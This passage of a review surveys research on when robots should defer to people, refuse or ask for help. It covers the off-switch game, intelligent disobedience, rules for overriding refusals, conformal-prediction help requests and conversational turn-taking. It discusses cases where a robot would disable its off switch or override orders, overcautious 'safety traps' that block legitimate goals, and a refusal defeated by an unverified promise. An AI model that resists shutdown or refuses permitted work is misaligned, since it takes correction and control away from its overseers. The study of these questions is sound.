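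The argument holds only if the person's decision is evidence of what is good for her. If the stop button worked at random half the time, waiting would be worth only half of 2, and the robot would do better to disable the button. The argument also depends on how uncertain the robot is. A robot that is 95% sure should defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time, and one that is completely certain has a reason to bypass anyone who ever makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

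This example simplifies the original model by using a fixed error rate. In the original, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which makes it safer for the robot to defer to them on serious matters. That assumption may overestimate a tired nurse at the end of a night shift. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that too much doubt makes a robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. This is a drawback of making a robot permanently unsure of itself so that it always defers.

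The model covers one decision, and the robot can learn what the person wants only from her. A robot that could learn this another way might have a reason to disable the switch, find out, and then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) changes the model so that each side sees only part of the situation. The robot may then have a reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational person, because it may know something she doesn't. The robot at the lift should therefore tell the nurse how long the samples will keep before it asks who goes first.

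The robot in the game has no goals apart from the nurse's, but the robot at the lift is carrying blood for another patient, whose doctor may be just as anxious. The calculation can show when to defer to the person whose interests are at stake, but not how to weigh her interests against somebody else's, so a hospital would need a priority rule. The game also covers only a single decision, so it leaves out how people and robots that meet every day may adapt to each other.

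### When obedience loses value

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person giving a robot a long series of orders. At each step, the robot either obeys or chooses a different action. The person's preferences are a set of weights on features of the options, such as speed or noise. The robot doesn't know the weights, but it can infer them from her orders and then choose the action that fits them best.

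A robot should always obey a person who never errs. If she sometimes errs, a robot that infers her preferences correctly does better on average than an obedient one because it can recognise orders that don't serve her aims, but to do better it must sometimes disobey. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are the best available. The worse her orders are, the larger its eventual advantage over an obedient robot, but the longer it takes to reach that advantage, because bad orders are also poor evidence of what she wants.

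This conclusion changes if the robot has the wrong model of her wishes. Suppose there are three routes to the laboratory, and the robot considers only time and battery use:

| Route | Minutes | Battery use |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 1% |
| Middle | 4 | 2% |
| Long | 6 | 3% |

The nurse orders the robot to take the middle route. No weighting of time and battery use makes that route the single best choice. She should pick the short route if she wants to save either, and the long one if she wants to use more of both. The robot concludes that she has made a mistake and takes the short route, which goes past an isolation room. She chose the middle route because of infection risk, which the robot's model does not include.

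Milli and colleagues found in simulations that a robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still ended up with the full benefit of its independence. They therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders regardless and checks, for each one, whether the preferences it would infer from that order alone would have led it to the same action. A robot with a good model would nearly always choose the same action, so if the actions often differ, the robot is probably missing something and should go on obeying. In simulation, a robot using this test did better than one without it when features were missing from the model, and just as well when none were.

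The test depends on how the robot estimates preferences. It works with maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the orders most probable, without prior assumptions about what people want. With this method, the robot also chooses the same actions even if it misjudges how error-prone the person is. With the theoretically optimal method, which starts from such assumptions, that misjudgment may change the robot's actions.

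All of this took place in simulation, where both the options and the simulated person's mistakes were random. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people's mistakes are not random. A nurse who habitually underestimates how long the lift takes would give consistent orders, and the robot might mistake her misjudgement for a preference. They advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime. That seems right for a ward, where people often have reasons that nobody has programmed into the robot.

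### Conditions for accepting an instruction

Some instructions call for a refusal even when the robot understands perfectly well what the person wants. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts an instruction. The delivery robot would have to ask itself:

- **Knowledge:** Do I know how to do this? (It may have no procedure for changing a dressing.)
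- **Capacity:** Am I physically able to do it? (It has no way to press the lift button.)
- **Priority and timing:** Can I do it right now? (It may be halfway through an urgent delivery.)
- **Social role:** Does this person have the authority to ask me? (A visitor may not send it to the pharmacy.)
- **Permissibility:** Would it break a rule about how I should behave? (It must not push past a patient on crutches.)

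A robot's next step after refusing a request should depend on why it refused. If it lacks the ability, it should ask for help. If it is busy, it can offer a later time. If the person lacks the authority to make the request, the robot can direct them to someone who has it.

Briggs and Scheutz wrote the last two conditions as a logical rule:

obligation(goal) and not permission(not goal) → adopt(goal).

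The robot adopts a goal if it has an obligation to pursue it and no permission to leave it undone. An order from a supervisor creates an obligation, except for a few goals that only an administrator can set. The robot has permission not to pursue any goal that might harm someone, including itself.

They demonstrated this with Nao, a small humanoid robot, at the edge of a table. When a person told it to walk forward, it refused because its sonar detected no support ahead. The person repeated the order. The robot had by then stored the belief that there was no support, so the safety rule stopped it from adopting the goal at all, and it answered that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The software treated the promise as an exception to the rule, and the robot walked when ordered again.

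The exchange shows why a robot should give a reason when it refuses, because the person learned what the obstacle was and could do something about it. But the robot had no way to check the promise, so anyone willing to lie could have made it walk off the table. Briggs and Scheutz presented the demonstration only as a proof of concept. They had written parts of the explanations by hand and had not yet tested the system with ordinary users. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) later argued that the phrasing of a refusal matters too, and how people react to a moral refusal is a question for experiments.

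### Who may override a refusal

Robots make mistakes, so people must sometimes be able to override their refusals. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a robot check whether a request is feasible, safe, in line with norms and efficient, in that order. It then sets out which refusals a person may override. Nobody can override a refusal when the task is impossible. A person may accept a risk to herself but may not impose one on bystanders, who have not consented to it. In an emergency, she may override a refusal if the task endangers only the robot or if the robot has judged another task more important. She would have to show that she has the authority and accept liability for the result.

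Slavkovik and colleagues are inconsistent about whether people may override a robot's refusal when their order endangers themselves. In one example, a blind person tells a robot guide dog to cross while a driver is running a red light, and they hold that the person should have no choice. Yet their summary of the rules lets users override a refusal that protects the users' own safety. Their other example, a surgeon who chooses a risky approach despite a medical robot's objection, suggests a way to resolve the conflict. The surgeon knows and accepts the risk, but the blind person doesn't know about the car. An override should count only if the person understands the danger, so the robot should have to explain it first if there is time.

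Slavkovik and colleagues also regard machines as tools that extend a person's will. They would therefore let a user override a refusal made on legal or moral grounds, after a structured dialogue, if she understands the violation and accepts liability. One of their examples is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails. The recipients of those emails, like bystanders near a dangerous robot, have not consented, and it is hard to see why a user's acceptance of liability should justify overriding a refusal that protects the recipients but not one that protects the bystanders.

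### Intelligent disobedience

Guide dogs provide the best-known case for a machine that overrules people. A blind handler can use the command "hop up" to urge a stalled dog forward, and trainers teach the dog to ignore it when moving would be dangerous. In Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, this is the model for a guide robot, which would need to go through five steps:

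1. Know its standing objectives, above all to keep the handler safe.
2. Work out what the handler wants now, such as to reach a shop across the road.
3. Recognise how the handler means to get there, for instance by the nearest crossing.
4. Check whether that plan conflicts with the objectives.
5. If it does, find a response, which might be to wait, suggest another crossing or refuse to move.

Mirsky and Stone want the robot to disobey only as a last resort, after asking for clarification or explaining the problem if either could settle the matter. When it does have to act, the force it uses must match the danger, since a handler who drifts towards the kerb needs a different response from one who is about to step in front of a car.

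Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, distinguishes rejecting a single command from objecting to the plan behind it. A guide robot might be able to take the next turn safely but recognise that the route leads to a crossing the handler cannot manage. It should raise the problem while another route is still available. This requires far more than checking each instruction, because the robot has to infer a whole plan from a few commands. Mirsky also describes stronger forms of disobedience. A surgical robot might pause a surgeon's stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding, and a warehouse robot might leave its fenced area to move explosives away from a fire.

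Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, model the guide-dog case mathematically. A leader proposes actions, and a follower obeys or blocks them. The leader can recognise an action that reaches the goal but cannot tell a harmful action from a harmless one, while the follower can distinguish all three. The follower gains a point for blocking a harmful action and loses one for blocking a safe one. Hornig and Mirsky conclude that if a safe path to the goal exists, the pair will reach it under optimal play, even though the follower gets no reward for arriving. If no safe path exists, they may end up in a "safety trap", where the follower keeps preventing harm and the leader never reaches the goal. For example, a robot escorting a patient to a scan could keep refusing blocked or dangerous routes, so that the patient stays safe but misses the appointment.

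One objection is that a robot must know it is right before it overrules people. Hornig and Mirsky give their follower perfect knowledge of which actions in the game are harmful, but they acknowledge that real systems make mistakes. Suppose one command in a hundred is dangerous, and the robot correctly classifies 95% of dangerous commands and 95% of safe ones. In 10,000 commands it will rightly refuse 95 and wrongly refuse 495, so about five out of six refusals will be mistakes.

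Refusing may still be worthwhile at a kerb, because a mistaken refusal delays the handler by a few seconds and a correct one may save a life. Refusal is much harder to justify for a robot bringing blood to a bleeding patient, where stopping can also kill. The case for disobedience is therefore strongest when the robot can detect a danger that the person cannot, and when stopping does little harm. In other settings, the robot needs calibrated confidence before its own judgement can justify a refusal, and a person who knows the situation should be able to overrule it.

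A robot that is right about a danger may still be wrong to refuse an order. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a household robot that refuses to fetch a beer because its owner is an alcoholic. The robot may be right about the harm, but the owner knows about it too. Unlike the guide dog, which protects a goal its handler already has, the robot substitutes its own judgement for the owner's. Mirsky and Stone accept that disobedience can conflict with a duty to respect people's autonomy, and that designers become accountable for what a disobedient robot does.

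Mirsky proposes starting with narrow cases, in which researchers assume that the robot's objectives fully match those of its human teammates, define clearly where it may act alone, and leave ultimate control with its human designers. She also warns that people could get round a robot's safeguards by exploiting its capacity to disobey. The assumption of matching objectives nearly holds for a guide robot with one handler. It doesn't hold for a delivery robot on a ward, because the delivery robot works for many patients at once and a refusal that protects one may harm another.

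## Calibrated requests for help, tested in simulation and on robot arms

To decide whether to act or ask for help, a robot needs to estimate how reliable its confidence is. Many robots now plan with a large language model, a program that has learned from text how to turn an instruction into actions, and these models sometimes assign high confidence to wrong plans. For example, if a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic one are both on the counter, a robot that guesses may put in the metal bowl and start a fire.

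*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed KnowNo, a method that lets a robot's designers choose an error rate and makes the robot ask for help often enough to meet it. Researchers studying help requests have since mostly tried to get the same guarantee with fewer questions, or to extend it to teams of robots and to robots that don't plan in words.

### How KnowNo decides to ask

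KnowNo turns the choice of the next action into a multiple-choice question.

1. The language model reads a description of the objects in view, the instruction and a few examples from other situations. It writes four possible actions, A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model picks the correct option, and the software records the probability it gives to each letter.
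3. The software drops every option whose probability is below a cut-off. The options that survive are the prediction set.
4. If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. If several do, it asks the person to choose between them.

Scoring single letters instead of sentences keeps the length of an action's description from affecting its score. A language model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for each word, so long sentences score lower than short ones even when they describe better actions.

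The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book. The method needs calibration cases, which are example situations with known right answers. Each case's score is one minus the confidence the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means the model did badly.

Suppose the designers of the ward's delivery robot have 20 calibration cases and accept an error rate of 15%. They sort the 20 scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position

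(20 + 1) × (1 − 0.15) = 17.85, rounded up to 18.

If the 18th smallest score is 0.72, the cut-off is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28, and the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.28. When the nurse says "take these to the hatch", the model gives 0.48 to hatch B and 0.35 to hatch A. The robot keeps both options, so it asks which one she means. If she says "take these to the hatch by the stairs" and the confidences are 0.81 and 0.12, the robot keeps only one option and sets off.

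The new instruction has a score too, although the robot can't compute it without knowing the right answer. If the instruction comes from the same source as the 20 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 21 places when all the scores are ranked together. The chance that it lands in one of the lowest 18 places is 18/21, or about 86%. Whenever it does, the score is at most 0.72, so the right answer has a confidence of at least 0.28 and survives. In general, with N calibration cases and an error rate of ε,

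P(right answer survives) ≥ (N + 1)(1 − ε) / (N + 1) = 1 − ε.

If the person always picks the right option when the robot offers it, the robot chooses wrongly only when the set does not include the right option. The guarantee about the set therefore also applies to the robot's plan.

This argument holds even if the model's confidences are poor. A poor model gets higher scores on the calibration cases, which lowers the cut-off and leads to more questions. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E over A and B. The method still met its target, but the share of tasks that led to a question rose from 67% to 86%.

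The robot can still choose wrongly without asking for help. If the model gives 0.75 to the wrong hatch and 0.20 to the right one, only the wrong hatch stays in the set of options, so the robot doesn't ask. Conformal prediction limits how often the right answer is left out, but it doesn't identify the cases where this happens.

The 86% is also an average over the sets of 20 cases that the designers might have collected. By the standard formula for this variation, about one set in eleven would give a cut-off that keeps the right answer less than 75% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a slightly stricter cut-off, so that they could be 99% sure of reaching the target with the cases they had. For a target of 85%, that means aiming for about 89%.

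### Tasks with several steps

A robot that fetches a tray, loads it and delivers it makes three decisions. If each is right 85% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 61% of the time. The ranking argument also no longer holds, because the robot's earlier actions affect the situations it meets later, so those situations aren't fresh draws from the same source.

Ren and colleagues solve both problems by calibrating on whole tasks. A task's score is one minus the lowest confidence the model gives to the right action at any step. If those confidences are 0.81, 0.48 and 0.33, the score is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. The designers rank the task scores and find the cut-off as before, and the robot applies that cut-off at every step. It doesn't need to see the later steps, because the lowest confidence in a task reaches the cut-off exactly when all of them do. With an error rate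 of 15%, the robot keeps the right action as an option at every step in at least 85% of tasks.

The drawback is that the robot asks more questions, because a long task has more chances to include a weak step, which lowers the cut-off for all the others. The calibration cases also take longer to prepare. Labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for tasks with several steps.

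### Tests on a simulated table and on real robots

The simulated tests used a robot arm and a table with three bowls and three blocks. Some instructions used an unusual word for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. Others gave a vague number, such as "a few blocks", or didn't specify which side of a bowl to put a block on. Ren and colleagues ran 200 trials for each method on each kind of instruction, with a target success rate of 85%.

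The experiments compared KnowNo with five alternatives. Simple Set uses the model's confidences without correcting them and adds options, starting with the most probable, until their total passes the target. Ensemble Set runs the model 20 times with different examples and counts the votes. Two others prompt the model, one for a list of plausible options and the other for a label of "certain" or "uncertain". The fifth never asks for help. KnowNo stayed closest to the target overall, and the alternatives drifted further from it as the instructions became more ambiguous. Ensemble Set sometimes did well with few questions, but it took 20 times as much computing, and in some situations none of its 20 runs found the right answer.

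Ren and colleagues then ran tests on real robots. In one test, an arm sorted toy food according to the preferences of a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked sweets, but the model saw only some of these preferences. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched or threw away objects. Some instructions were ambiguous, and some could be unsafe, like the one about the bowl. To make the comparison fair, the researchers adjusted Simple Set until it planned as accurately as KnowNo in simulation.

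| Test | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | Never |

In their summary, Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than the alternatives. The 24% figure comes from the simulated table, at certain success rates. On the real robots, the reduction was 14 percentage points in both tests. The reduction was smaller when they counted whole sorting tasks instead of steps. The robot asked at least one question in 92% of tasks with KnowNo and in all of them with Simple Set.

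The guarantee assumes that the text description of the scene is accurate and that the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses. In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but finished only 76% of its tasks, because a correct plan can still fail if, for example, the gripper drops a bottle.

### Over-asking and over-stepping

A robot can reach its target success rate by asking about nearly everything. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) therefore measures two errors that the success rate doesn't show. The over-ask rate is the share of clear instructions that the robot is unsure about, and the over-step rate is the share of its confident decisions that are wrong.

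They also changed how the model prepares its answer. Before deployment, people mark the right options in a set of practice tasks, and the model writes an explanation of why those options are right. For each new instruction, the software finds the three most similar practice tasks and gives their explanations to the model, which then reasons about the new case in the same way. The robot can act on the model's stated choice ("direct prediction") or apply a conformal cut-off to the model's confidences. The test used GPT-4 Turbo and household tasks with added safety hazards. The two conformal methods had a target of 85%.

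| Method | Right option in set | Asked for help | Over-ask rate | Over-step rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

KnowNo came within half a percentage point of its target success rate, but it asked for help on about half of the unambiguous instructions. When it acted without asking, it was wrong about a third of the time. It could still come close to the target because it rarely acted without asking, and a question counted as a success if the right option was among those the robot listed.

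The conformal introspective method removed most of the unnecessary questions, but the robot confidently did the wrong thing in about as many tasks as it did with KnowNo. KnowNo was confident in 22.5% of tasks and wrong in 35.3% of those, or about 8% of all tasks. The conformal introspective method was confident in 37% and wrong in 21.6% of those, also about 8% of all tasks. Its over-stepping rate was lower because it was confident in more tasks, with about the same number of errors.

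Direct prediction did much better on both measures, with confident mistakes in only about 1% of tasks, but it has no guarantee. A designer can't set its error rate to 5% instead of 15%, and nothing in the method would limit its errors on another ward. But a guarantee of 85% is of little use to a hospital if an uncalibrated method reaches 96.5% on its own test cases, so it makes sense to measure both methods there before choosing.

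Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. A robot may be unsure because the nurse's instruction has two meanings or because the model lacks information about blood samples. Only the nurse can say which meaning she intended, but a manual or another robot might supply the missing information.

### Asking other robots first

To choose actions for a whole team of robots at once, a language model would have to score every combination of their actions. If each robot has 28 possible actions, two robots have 784 combinations and 15 robots have about 5 × 10²¹, far too many to score. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) has the robots choose one after another, each seeing the choices made before its own, so 15 robots need only 15 × 28 = 420 scores per round. The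 paper's system, S-ATLAS, treats all the choices as steps of one long task and calibrates on the weakest step, as KnowNo does.

S-ATLAS was tested on 110 simulated household missions with up to 15 robots. With GPT-3.5 and a target of 90%, the robots produced a correct plan 94.6% of the time and needed help with 4.4% of their decisions. Raising the target to 95% increased that share to 8.1%. The choice of model made a bigger difference. With the small model Llama 2-7b, the robots needed help with 25% of decisions at the lower target and 40% at the higher one. In a smaller comparison with two robots, a 90% target and the newer Llama 3-8b, S-ATLAS needed help 8% of the time, while a single planner for both robots needed it 30% of the time.

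An unsure robot in S-ATLAS can ask its teammates for help before it asks a person. The whole team chooses again in a different order, which may make every robot sure. In one mission, a robot had to fetch a water bottle from a closed fridge and could not decide between going to the bottle and going to the fridge. When another robot chose first, the other robot was sure it should go to the fridge. Wang and colleagues left this step out of their main tests to reduce computation. They tested it separately on five missions, and in two of them the robots no longer needed a person's help.

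Five missions are too few to say how often this would work. The teammates also add no new information, since they all have the same description of the scene and the same language model. Changing the order until all of them are sure may even do harm, because it selects for confident answers, some of which will be wrong. Wang and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds because the order can vary in the calibration cases too. That argument covers an order picked at random, but it isn't clear that it covers one picked because it made all the teammates sure. On the ward, it would be better to ask a second robot whether it has driven past hatch A this morning.

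### Learning a better score

KnowNo's score uses only the model's confidence. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) train a small neural network to compute the score from many features of the situation. They then calibrate it on separate cases, so the ranking argument still applies.

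In simulated navigation with faulty sensors, standard conformal prediction gave the robot the same safety margin everywhere, while the learned score widened the margin in narrow places and reduced it in open ones. With the learned score, the robot reached its goal in 91.5% of trials, compared with 87.8% for the standard method, and detours lengthened its path by 4.5% instead of 12.2%. It also spent slightly more of its journey within 20 centimetres of an obstacle, which might matter more in a corridor full of patients than in simulation.

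Kumar and colleagues did not test help requests, but their method made prediction sets 4.7–9.9% smaller in image classification. Smaller sets should mean fewer questions, but only if some shrink to a single option, because cutting a set from four options to three still means interrupting the nurse.

### Robots that do not plan in words

Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction and produce movements directly. They have no list of options to score, so a robot using one needs an alarm that goes off while it is moving. *SAFE* (2025) cites success rates of 80–90% for such models on familiar tasks and 30–60% on new ones, so the alarm matters most on tasks it wasn't trained for.

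SAFE computes a failure score at each moment from the model's internal activity, which follows similar patterns when different tasks go wrong. It sets off the alarm when the score passes a threshold that changes during the task. In simulation, if one run on a new task fails and another succeeds, SAFE gives the failed run the higher score about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 54–62% for methods based on the probabilities of the model's own outputs. *INSIGHT* (2025) got better results from such probabilities by training a second model on how they change over time. It found conformal prediction useful mainly as a baseline and called for methods designed for actions that unfold over many steps.

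SAFE's guarantee differs from KnowNo's. SAFE calibrates its threshold on successful runs, so a setting of 10% means that the alarm interrupts at most 10% of successful runs. The setting doesn't limit how many failures the alarm misses, so a hospital couldn't use it to work out how often the robot will spill a sample without warning. SAFE also calibrates on familiar tasks, so even the limit on false alarms isn't guaranteed on new ones.

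Three papers from 2026 address parts of this problem. *VLA-FAIL* raises an alarm if either of two scores passes its threshold, which should catch more failures. But if each score alone gives false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the two together can give them in up to 10%. *FailureSpot* tries to find the moment when a failure begins, because an alarm raised after a robot has dropped a tray is too late to help. *VLA-Scope* uses the first image and the instruction to estimate how a task differs from the training tasks, and uses that estimate in its prediction.

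After an alarm, the robot still has to work out what kind of help it needs. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses a calibrated model to judge what several candidate movements would achieve. If the instruction is ambiguous, the robot asks the user. If none of the movements would work, it asks for retraining, because clarifying the instruction would not teach it a new skill, such as opening a stiff drawer.

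### Do new situations resemble the calibration cases?

The ranking argument holds only if new instructions come from the same source as the calibration cases. A hospital that calibrates its robot on day-shift instructions has no guarantee for the night shift, or after the laboratory moves to another floor. Wang and colleagues point to robust versions of conformal prediction, which keep the guarantee if new cases differ from the old ones by no more than a stated amount, though someone has to estimate that amount.

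Even when nothing changes, the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose 80% of instructions are routine and the robot keeps the right option in 95% of them, while the other 20% are unusual and it keeps the right option in only 45%. The overall rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85%, so the robot meets its target while failing on more than half of the unusual requests, which on a ward may well be the urgent ones.

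Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, avoid the assumption by adjusting the system as it works. Applied to help requests, their rule would raise or lower the robot's readiness to act after every decision:

new readiness = old readiness + step × (ε − loss),

where the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. With ε at 0.15, a mistake lowers readiness by 0.85 of a step and a success raises it by 0.15. If more than 15% of decisions are mistakes, readiness falls and the robot asks more. Adding up the changes over T decisions gives

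average loss = ε + (first readiness − last readiness) / (step × T).

As long as the robot has a safe setting, such as asking about everything, readiness can't fall below some limit. The last term therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, even if the situations change in the worst possible way.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of robot navigation among pedestrians, a factory conveyor belt and share trading, but not on help requests. It would be harder to use on a ward, because the robot has to find out soon after each decision whether it was right, and a misdelivered sample may go unnoticed for hours. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so the robot may make several mistakes in a row before it becomes careful enough.

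### Does the person answer correctly?

Ren and colleagues assumed that the person always gives the right answer. If 10% of her answers are wrong and the robot asks for help on 67% of tasks, as it did in the kitchen, wrong answers affect up to 6.7% of tasks. A guaranteed success rate of 85% then falls to about 78%. Asking is worthwhile only if the person is reliable enough, as the off-switch calculation showed.

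Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested how people use such sets in a randomised trial that didn't involve robots. In the main experiment, 450 people identified objects in briefly shown photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. Some had no help, some always saw the model's top three answers, and some saw a conformal set. The two kinds of list contained the right answer equally often. People did better with conformal sets than with top-three lists in all three tasks, but they weren't consistently faster.

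The results give less support to KnowNo's assumption. In the emotion task, the conformal set contained the right answer about 92% of the time, but people chose it only 59% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 57% when Cresswell and colleagues used a version of the method that raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 options.

A nurse asked which hatch she meant will do much better than a stranger guessing the emotion behind a comment, because she knows what she meant. The trial is a better guide to questions of fact, such as which of three similar vials the robot should pick up. People in the trial chose an answer from the conformal set 92–99% of the time, depending on the task, even though they were free to choose any other. This hints that if the right vial is missing from the robot's list, a busy nurse may pick a wrong one instead of saying that none of them fits.

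### Do questions cost nothing?

KnowNo is designed to keep the average number of options small, but it doesn't account for the burden of interrupting someone. A robot that received 30 instructions in a shift and asked for help as often as in the kitchen tests would interrupt somebody 20 times. Ren and colleagues made the test instructions ambiguous on purpose, so a robot given real ones would probably ask less often, but its questions would still add to the frequent interruptions nurses already face. The method also assumes that somebody is there to answer.

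*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) treats asking for help as an action that a robot can choose at each moment, instead of carrying on, as it explores an area. The robot learns from past requests when help is likely to speed up its progress, taking into account how skilled the operator seems to be. For example, it would learn to ask for help when stuck in front of a closed door, but to carry on when slowly working its way round a trolley.

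This approach gives up KnowNo's guarantee. If a robot learns that nurses are slow to answer at breakfast, it may ask less often then, even though it is just as likely to be wrong. A hospital could combine the two methods by using conformal prediction to find the doubtful cases and a learned rule to decide whether the robot asks now, asks later or waits somewhere harmless. The learned rule should not allow the robot to act while a case is still in doubt.

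### Wording the request

A request also has to tell the listener what to do. The prediction set helps because the robot can ask "Hatch A or hatch B?" instead of just saying it is unsure. But irrelevant options can make the question less useful. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a person asks for a soda and the robot offers Coke, Sprite or an apple. In their test, 51% of KnowNo's sets included an option that did not fit the instruction, compared with 27.5% for the conformal introspective method and 5.5% for direct prediction.

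When the robot needs a physical action from someone, it can choose its words by predicting how that person will interpret them. The roboticist Stefanie Tellex and colleagues proposed this in 2014 under the name "inverse semantics". As *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) describes it, the robot picks the sentence that gives the listener the best chance of taking the action it needs:

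best request = the words that maximise P(listener takes the needed action | words, scene).

They compared three versions. The simplest makes the same request in every situation. The second uses a model of the scene to describe the action it needs, and the full version also models how the listener might understand that description.

Suppose the delivery robot needs a visitor to hand it one of two trays, the one with red-capped tubes. A fixed "Please help me" might lead to the right action 10% of the time. The second version might choose "Please hand me the tray" because it accurately describes the action the robot needs, but the visitor would have to guess between the two trays and would be right half the time. The full version would choose "Please hand me the tray with the red caps" because it might work 95% of the time. These probabilities are invented. The same calculation would rule out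 "specimen carrier" for a visitor, who doesn't know the term, but might allow it for a nurse.

The robot therefore needs to know something about the person it is asking. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* points out that earlier studies had not tested how people with different knowledge of the scene or of the robot's controls respond to the same request. It also describes a study by Yu and colleagues in which robots asked for help in public places, and people's willingness to help depended on whether the request was plain, emotional or playful.

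A specific request also depends on a correct diagnosis. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested whether software could name the type of failure as well as detect it. On real robots doing familiar tasks, it was right 54–57% of the time, depending on how the researchers labelled the training examples, compared with 20% for guessing. On unfamiliar tasks it was right 13–22% of the time, which is no better than guessing. If a robot tells a visitor its gripper is jammed when the bottle is stuck to the shelf, she will try to fix the wrong problem. Until diagnosis improves, a robot would do better to report what it was trying to do and what it can observe: "I am trying to lift this bottle, and it is not moving. Can you lift it for me?"

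## Turn-taking models tested on recorded conversation

A well-worded request for help can still come at a bad moment. If a robot asks a nurse "Hatch A or hatch B?" while she is speaking, it interrupts her, and if it waits too long after she finishes, she may have walked off. Researchers have mostly studied this timing in recordings of people talking to each other. A recording shows exactly when each person started and stopped speaking, and anyone can test a new model on it.

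### The rules of conversation

Most of this work goes back to Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, who studied tape recordings of natural conversation. They noticed that nobody fixes in advance who will speak, in what order or for how long. Yet one person nearly always speaks at a time, and overlaps are common but short. In their account, people build turns from units such as a word, a clause or a sentence, and the speaker may change at the end of each unit. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, restate the three rules that apply at each of these points:

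1. If the current speaker has chosen the next one, for instance by name or with a look, the current speaker must stop and the chosen person should start.
2. If the current speaker has chosen nobody, anyone may start, and the first to do so gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the current speaker may go on.

The next speaker usually starts quickly. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* describes a comparison of ten languages by Stivers and colleagues, in which answers to yes-or-no questions came 208 milliseconds after the question on average. The averages for individual languages ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish. *Human turn-taking development* cites a newer study of 24 languages with an average of 59 milliseconds. *Expanded transition spaces* describes slower conversations in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, where about half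 of the recorded silences lasted longer than 0.9 seconds.

People need at least 600 milliseconds to prepare even a single word, so someone who replies after 200 milliseconds must have started planning while the other person was still talking. *Timing in Conversation* gives the example of a café customer who can start preparing an order after hearing little more than "What can …?"

Levinson and Torreira also work out how long a reply would take if listeners waited for silence. A listener needs about 200 milliseconds to tell a silence from the brief closure in an ordinary consonant, and another 350 to choose between two prepared replies. That makes 550 milliseconds, but 70–82% of replies start within 500. Heldner and Edlund, whose data they used, had argued that listeners might have time to react to silence, because over 40% of the intervals between speakers exceed 200 milliseconds. They added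 that listeners could also react to the speaker's tone of voice just before the silence. Levinson and Torreira reject the first point but largely accept the second, and a machine can also use tone of voice.

Gaps of 700 milliseconds or more between turns tend to come before refusals and reservations, and in experiments listeners suspected an unwelcome answer after 600 milliseconds. A robot that always pauses that long before saying "yes" may therefore sound reluctant.

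### The trade-off in silence thresholds

Many spoken dialogue systems treat a silence of fixed length as the end of a turn. *TurnGPT* (Ekstedt and Skantze, 2020) gives 700 milliseconds as a typical threshold. This causes problems because people pause longer within their own turns than between turns, by about 140 milliseconds on average in measurements cited by Levinson and Torreira. The turn-taking rules predict this difference, because a speaker continues only after everyone else has passed up the chance to start.

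Qi and Skantze (2026), in *MuVAP*, measured silences in telephone calls and in unedited web videos of people chatting. Their figures show how often a system with a fixed threshold would interrupt:

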